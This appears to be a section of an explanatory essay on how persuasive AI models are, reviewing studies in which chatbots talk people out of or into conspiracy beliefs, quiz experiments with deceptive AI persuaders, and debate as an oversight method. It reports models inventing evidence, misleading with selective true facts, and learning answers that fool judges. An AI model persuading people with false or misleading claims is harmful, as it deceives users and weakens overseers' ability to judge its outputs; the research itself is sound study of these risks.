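The argumentative theory of reasoning, from the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, offers some support for the optimistic view. They hold that people reason mainly to persuade others and to evaluate what others tell them. People are biased when they look for reasons for their own opinions, but fairly demanding when they judge other people's arguments. This would explain why groups that argue solve some logic problems better than individuals do.

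In a well-known puzzle, four cards have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7. The task is to pick the cards that could disprove the rule that a vowel always has an even number on its back. Many people pick A and 4. The answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could. In a group working on the puzzle, anyone who sees this can explain it to the others in a sentence.

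Few disputes have an answer this easy to demonstrate. A short falsehood, such as the claim that aircraft spray chemicals to control people's behavior, can take much longer to correct than to state.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then spent three rounds trying to talk them out of it, which took about eight minutes. A control group talked to the model about something else. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second. The researchers recontacted participants from the first experiment after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change in belief since the conversation.

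The exact figures need some caution. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that the researchers found inconsistencies in how they had screened participants, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The corrected data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand released in September 2026 still show a reduction of about 20 percent that lasted two months. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students also reproduced the results in two experiments of their own.

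The conversations seem to have persuaded people mainly through facts. Of the variations tested in *Just the Facts* (2026), a follow-up by the same team, which included halving the length, only removing facts made the conversations less effective.

The AI also failed to talk people out of believing in real conspiracies, such as the CIA's MK-Ultra experiments on unwitting subjects, according to The Star's *Why AI is better than humans at talking people out of their conspiracy theory beliefs* (2024). This may reflect the accuracy of the AI's claims rather than people's ability to tell good arguments from bad ones. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of the claims true and none false. A persuader that keeps to the facts has few arguments against a true belief, so testing whether people can recognize bad arguments requires a persuader that also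 makes false claims.

### Talking people into them

Costello and colleagues ran that test with 3,996 Americans. Each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued either for it or against it. The researchers allowed the model to invent evidence in every experiment except the third. An automated fact-checker rated about nine in ten of the theories false. The table shows how far belief moved, in points out of 100, and what share of the model's supporting claims the fact-checker rated false when the model argued for the theory.

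| Model | Rise when arguing for | Fall when arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

When the models were free to lie, neither truth nor falsehood had a consistent advantage. The difference is not statistically significant in the first two rows, and it changes direction among the newer models. Participants in the first experiment rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as stronger. But one result in that experiment favored the truth, since 16 percent of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against a theory, compared with 7 percent when it argued for one.

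Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its success at promoting the theories by about two thirds. In 15 percent of those conversations it didn't argue for the theory at all, and it often argued against it. Even without that instruction, GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories it was asked to promote, and belief fell by 14 points. In both cases truth had the advantage because the model avoided misleading people, which debate can't count on a dishonest debater to do.

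Accurate claims can also mislead. When the truth-constrained GPT-4o did argue for a theory, its effect was 64 percent as large as the standard model's, apparently because it emphasized suggestive facts and left out context. Barnes and Christiano's debaters also combined true claims to create a false impression. Certified quotations, which many debate experiments rely on, would not prevent this tactic.

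We can't compare how long the two effects last, because the researchers corrected the false claims immediately, for ethical reasons, and nobody knows whether the new beliefs would have lasted two months. Experiments on political opinions, where neither side is simply true, give a rough idea. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that chatbots supporting rival presidential candidates each moved some of the other side's voters, and that the effects were weaker but still evident a month later. The reduction in conspiracy beliefs seems to have lasted better, but the topics are too different for a firm conclusion.

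### More claims, less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues studied what makes an AI system persuasive by having 19 models argue for positions on 707 political issues in conversations with nearly 77,000 UK adults. They assigned each model one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Providing plenty of facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 when the only instruction was to be as persuasive as possible.

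Strategies that led models to make more checkable claims were generally more persuasive, and each additional claim corresponded to a gain of about 0.3 points. The researchers varied the strategies, not the number of claims directly, so something else about the fact-heavy conversations may explain part of the gain.

The extra claims were often less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o used the fact-heavy strategy, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under the other strategies. For GPT-4.5, accuracy was 56 percent compared with 70 percent in one experiment, and 72 percent compared with 82 percent in another.

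Selecting for persuasion had a similar effect. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, then used it to choose among at least 12 candidates at each turn. With open models, this made conversations 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, although nobody had asked for false claims. Training on a judge's approval can cause the same problem, as it did when models learned to write misleading answers that people approved.

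A claim seems to persuade people about equally well whether it is true or false. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims added no persuasive effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. A model that quickly produces many claims makes more mistakes, so the false claims themselves may not have been what persuaded people.

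An opponent would still have more to correct. In the most persuasive conditions, models made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7 percent, or six to seven, were inaccurate. In an average conversation they made 5.6, of which 16 percent, or about one, were inaccurate. A debater limited to 150 words per turn could properly answer one false claim but not six.

### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

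Quiz questions have correct answers, which political opinions rarely do. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers to ten two-option questions. On every question, a persuader tried to steer them toward an assigned answer, which was right about half the time. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person, who was paid for succeeding. A second experiment used DeepSeek v3 and a partly different set of questions. The table shows how often people answered correctly.

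| Persuader | No persuader | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% |

People chose the right answer 70 percent of the time without help. Claude raised their accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for the wrong one. It persuaded people 89 percent of the time for right answers and 46 percent for wrong ones, but that gap overstates the advantage of truth because people already tended to choose the right answer.

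Truth does better than falsehood if we measure each by the share of available answers it changed. People working alone got 29.8 percent of the questions wrong, and a truthful Claude removed about 41 percent of those errors. A deceptive Claude overturned about 22 percent of the answers that would have been right. But most answers started out right, so Claude's deception still added slightly more errors than its honesty removed. People may have been guessing on the questions they got wrong, and a guess is easy to change in either direction.

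Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied answers people were unsure of, whether right or wrong. In their first experiment, students answered 30 difficult questions about science, logic and probability and rated their confidence. GPT-4.5 later argued against one of the answers each student was least confident in. It persuaded 76 percent of students when its own answer was true and 82 percent when it was false, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

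Across the experiments, truth had an advantage only when people were already very confident. The advantage was about 1 point at 50 percent confidence and 17 points at 90 percent. Perhaps people who are confident and right often know why they are right, and can use that knowledge against a bad argument. If so, truth has its advantage among the people who need the least help, unlike the supervisor asking about the dam, who needs the arguments because she has no firm opinion of her own.

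### Being caught, and hearing the other side

In most of these experiments, the persuader has no opponent and loses nothing if the listener catches it lying. The quizzes carried a mild penalty for being caught, because the listener could become more suspicious. Liu and colleagues found that Claude's success at defending wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points with each new question, while its success with right answers did not fall significantly. When someone stayed at least 80 percent confident in the right answer despite Claude's arguments, their later agreement with Claude dropped from 73 to 61 percent.

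People learn much less about an adviser's reliability if nobody tells them the correct answers. Jones and colleagues had an assistant give students consistently right or consistently wrong advice on four questions, then tested whether it could change their answer to a fifth. When students learned the correct answer each time, the reliable assistant persuaded them 67 percent of the time and the unreliable one 21 percent. Without that feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, so a record of bad advice did not make the assistant less persuasive. A supervisor who could promptly learn the correct answers would have little need for scalable oversight.

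The listener can also have something to lose. In their last experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about the theory and say how likely they were to share it. The share who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points after arguments against it and rose by at most 9 points, depending on the model, after arguments for it. The researchers suggest that people are more careful when spreading a falsehood could damage their reputation. Judges might also be more careful if they had to answer for their verdicts, although the experiment didn't test that.

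The same researchers came closest to testing a reply when they had another copy of GPT-4o rebut the false claims in a second conversation. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the last experiment, people who had heard the case against a theory also had a corrective conversation, and they kept their new view. The second conversation therefore reversed false persuasion but not true persuasion, which is what debate requires.

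But the second speaker had a great advantage. It received the whole first conversation, including the persuader's instructions, and participants who had heard the case for a theory then read a notice that the AI might have used false information. A judge in a debate gets no such notice, and the dishonest side can attack the honest one just as freely.

Rahman and colleagues let both sides argue on equal terms about COVID-19. Debate made judges more accurate, while hearing from a single consultant did not. The correlation between judges' final verdicts and the truth was 0.41 after debate and 0.20 after consultancy. If true and false arguments were equally persuasive, hearing both would have left judges about as accurate as before. Some of the benefit may come from seeing both sides' sources rather than from their replies to each other.

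*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found a similar benefit. Competition can therefore give truth some advantage that it lacks in one-sided persuasion, though in that experiment it wasn't enough for most judges who began with a false general belief.
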